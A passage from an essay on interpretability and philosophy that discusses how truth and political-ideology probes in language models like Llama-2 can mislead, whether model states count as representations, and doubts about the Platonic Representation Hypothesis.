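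Being wrong about what the probe represents would explain this failure. Suppose a probe responds to whether the words in a sentence commonly go together. "Paris", "capital" and "France" do, so it correctly marks "Paris is the capital of France" as true. It gives "Paris is not the capital of France" a similar score, which is wrong. If such a probe got 90% of plain sentences right and ignored the word "not" entirely, it would get only 10% of their negations right. Researchers who tested it only on the plain sentences could not tell it from a probe that detects truth.

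A supporter of practical tests could fairly reply that the negated sentences are themselves a practical test, and that a good benchmark would include them. But somebody had to think of them first. Levinstein and Herrmann had a reason to try negation, because it reverses a sentence's truth and leaves most of its words in place. A researcher who has an account of what a probe might be detecting can work out which new inputs are likely to make it fail.

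Williams and colleagues report that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark built new collections of sentences in response to Levinstein and Herrmann's criticism, and also intervened on the directions they found to test whether the model used them. Levinstein and Herrmann had argued that a state counts as a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content.

For politics, the equivalent of "not" is a politician whose views don't match their party. A company could monitor American campaign news with Kim's probes for years without noticing that they mostly tracked party. The mistake would appear with a Republican who broke with the party, or in a country with different parties. In Nourji's results, even probes trained from scratch on members of the European Parliament reached only 0.42 in Llama-2 and 0.67 in Llama 3.1. Probes for members of the American Congress from the same years scored above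 0.8 in both models, so the age of the data isn't the main reason for the low European scores. The same heads tended to be the most predictive for both legislatures, but Nourji didn't test whether a direction learned from Congress works for Europeans.

### Whether models represent anything

Some philosophers would say that the political heads clearly represent something, whatever it turns out to be. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that memorisation and table look-up can't explain everything models do. On this account, a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables reliable behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in producing that behaviour.

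Information is the easiest condition to meet. Yetman defines it as

$$I(X,Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y)$$

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is what remains once *Y* is known. Suppose half of the lawmakers are Republicans, half say "death tax" rather than "estate tax", and the sign of a direction matches party in 90% of cases and the choice of phrase in 85%. The direction then carries 0.53 bits of information about party and 0.39 about the phrase, out of a possible 1 in each case. A map of Toronto likewise carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it. Yetman's other conditions rule out the ink, because nobody's navigation depends on it.

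By these conditions, the heads in Llama-2's earlier layers probably qualify, since changing them reliably changes how conservative an essay is. Steering also worked, though less well, for events after the model's training data ended, such as the 2023 American car workers' strike. Goldstein and Levinstein reach a similar conclusion about language models in general. They argue that the models meet five conditions drawn from rival theories, including that a representation has causal power and a structure that mirrors what it represents. Part of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT. They are much less sure that models have stable goals, which they consider necessary for beliefs and desires.

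Landau and Keren are more sceptical. They accept "representation" as a useful engineering term, but think that current claims about large models don't yet justify using the word in its philosophical sense. They mainly criticise the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow, because they all approach the structure of one underlying reality.

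The evidence comes from comparing which inputs have similar activations in each model. Suppose one model's activations for Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of about 0.1 to Ted Cruz. If the corresponding similarities in another model are 0.8 and 0.1, the two models are well aligned. But both could be grouping the senators by ideology, by party or by which articles mention them together. We can't tell which from the agreement between the models, so Fodor's problem applies to the pair as it did to the single model.

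The agreement between models may be weaker than it looks. Landau and Keren cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, who proved that accidental correlations become more common as models grow. When they corrected for this, much of the reported alignment disappeared, and what remained was more local. Two of the three models in Kim's study are also closely related, because Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama-2, so finding a political direction in both is weak evidence that models in general converge on one.

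These positions conflict less than they seem to. Yetman leaves open what models represent, and Landau and Keren's strongest objection is to inferring content from correlation or alignment alone. It's reasonable to say the political heads represent something about which side a text comes from, but premature to call it ideology.

Williams and colleagues want philosophers and interpretability researchers to work together on such questions, and their best argument is an example from research on introspection. Early studies tested whether models' reports about themselves were accurate. Philosophers pointed out that a model could report accurately from general knowledge of systems like itself, without access to its own states. Researchers, including one of those philosophers, then ran a stricter test of whether a model could predict its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first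 one's outputs.
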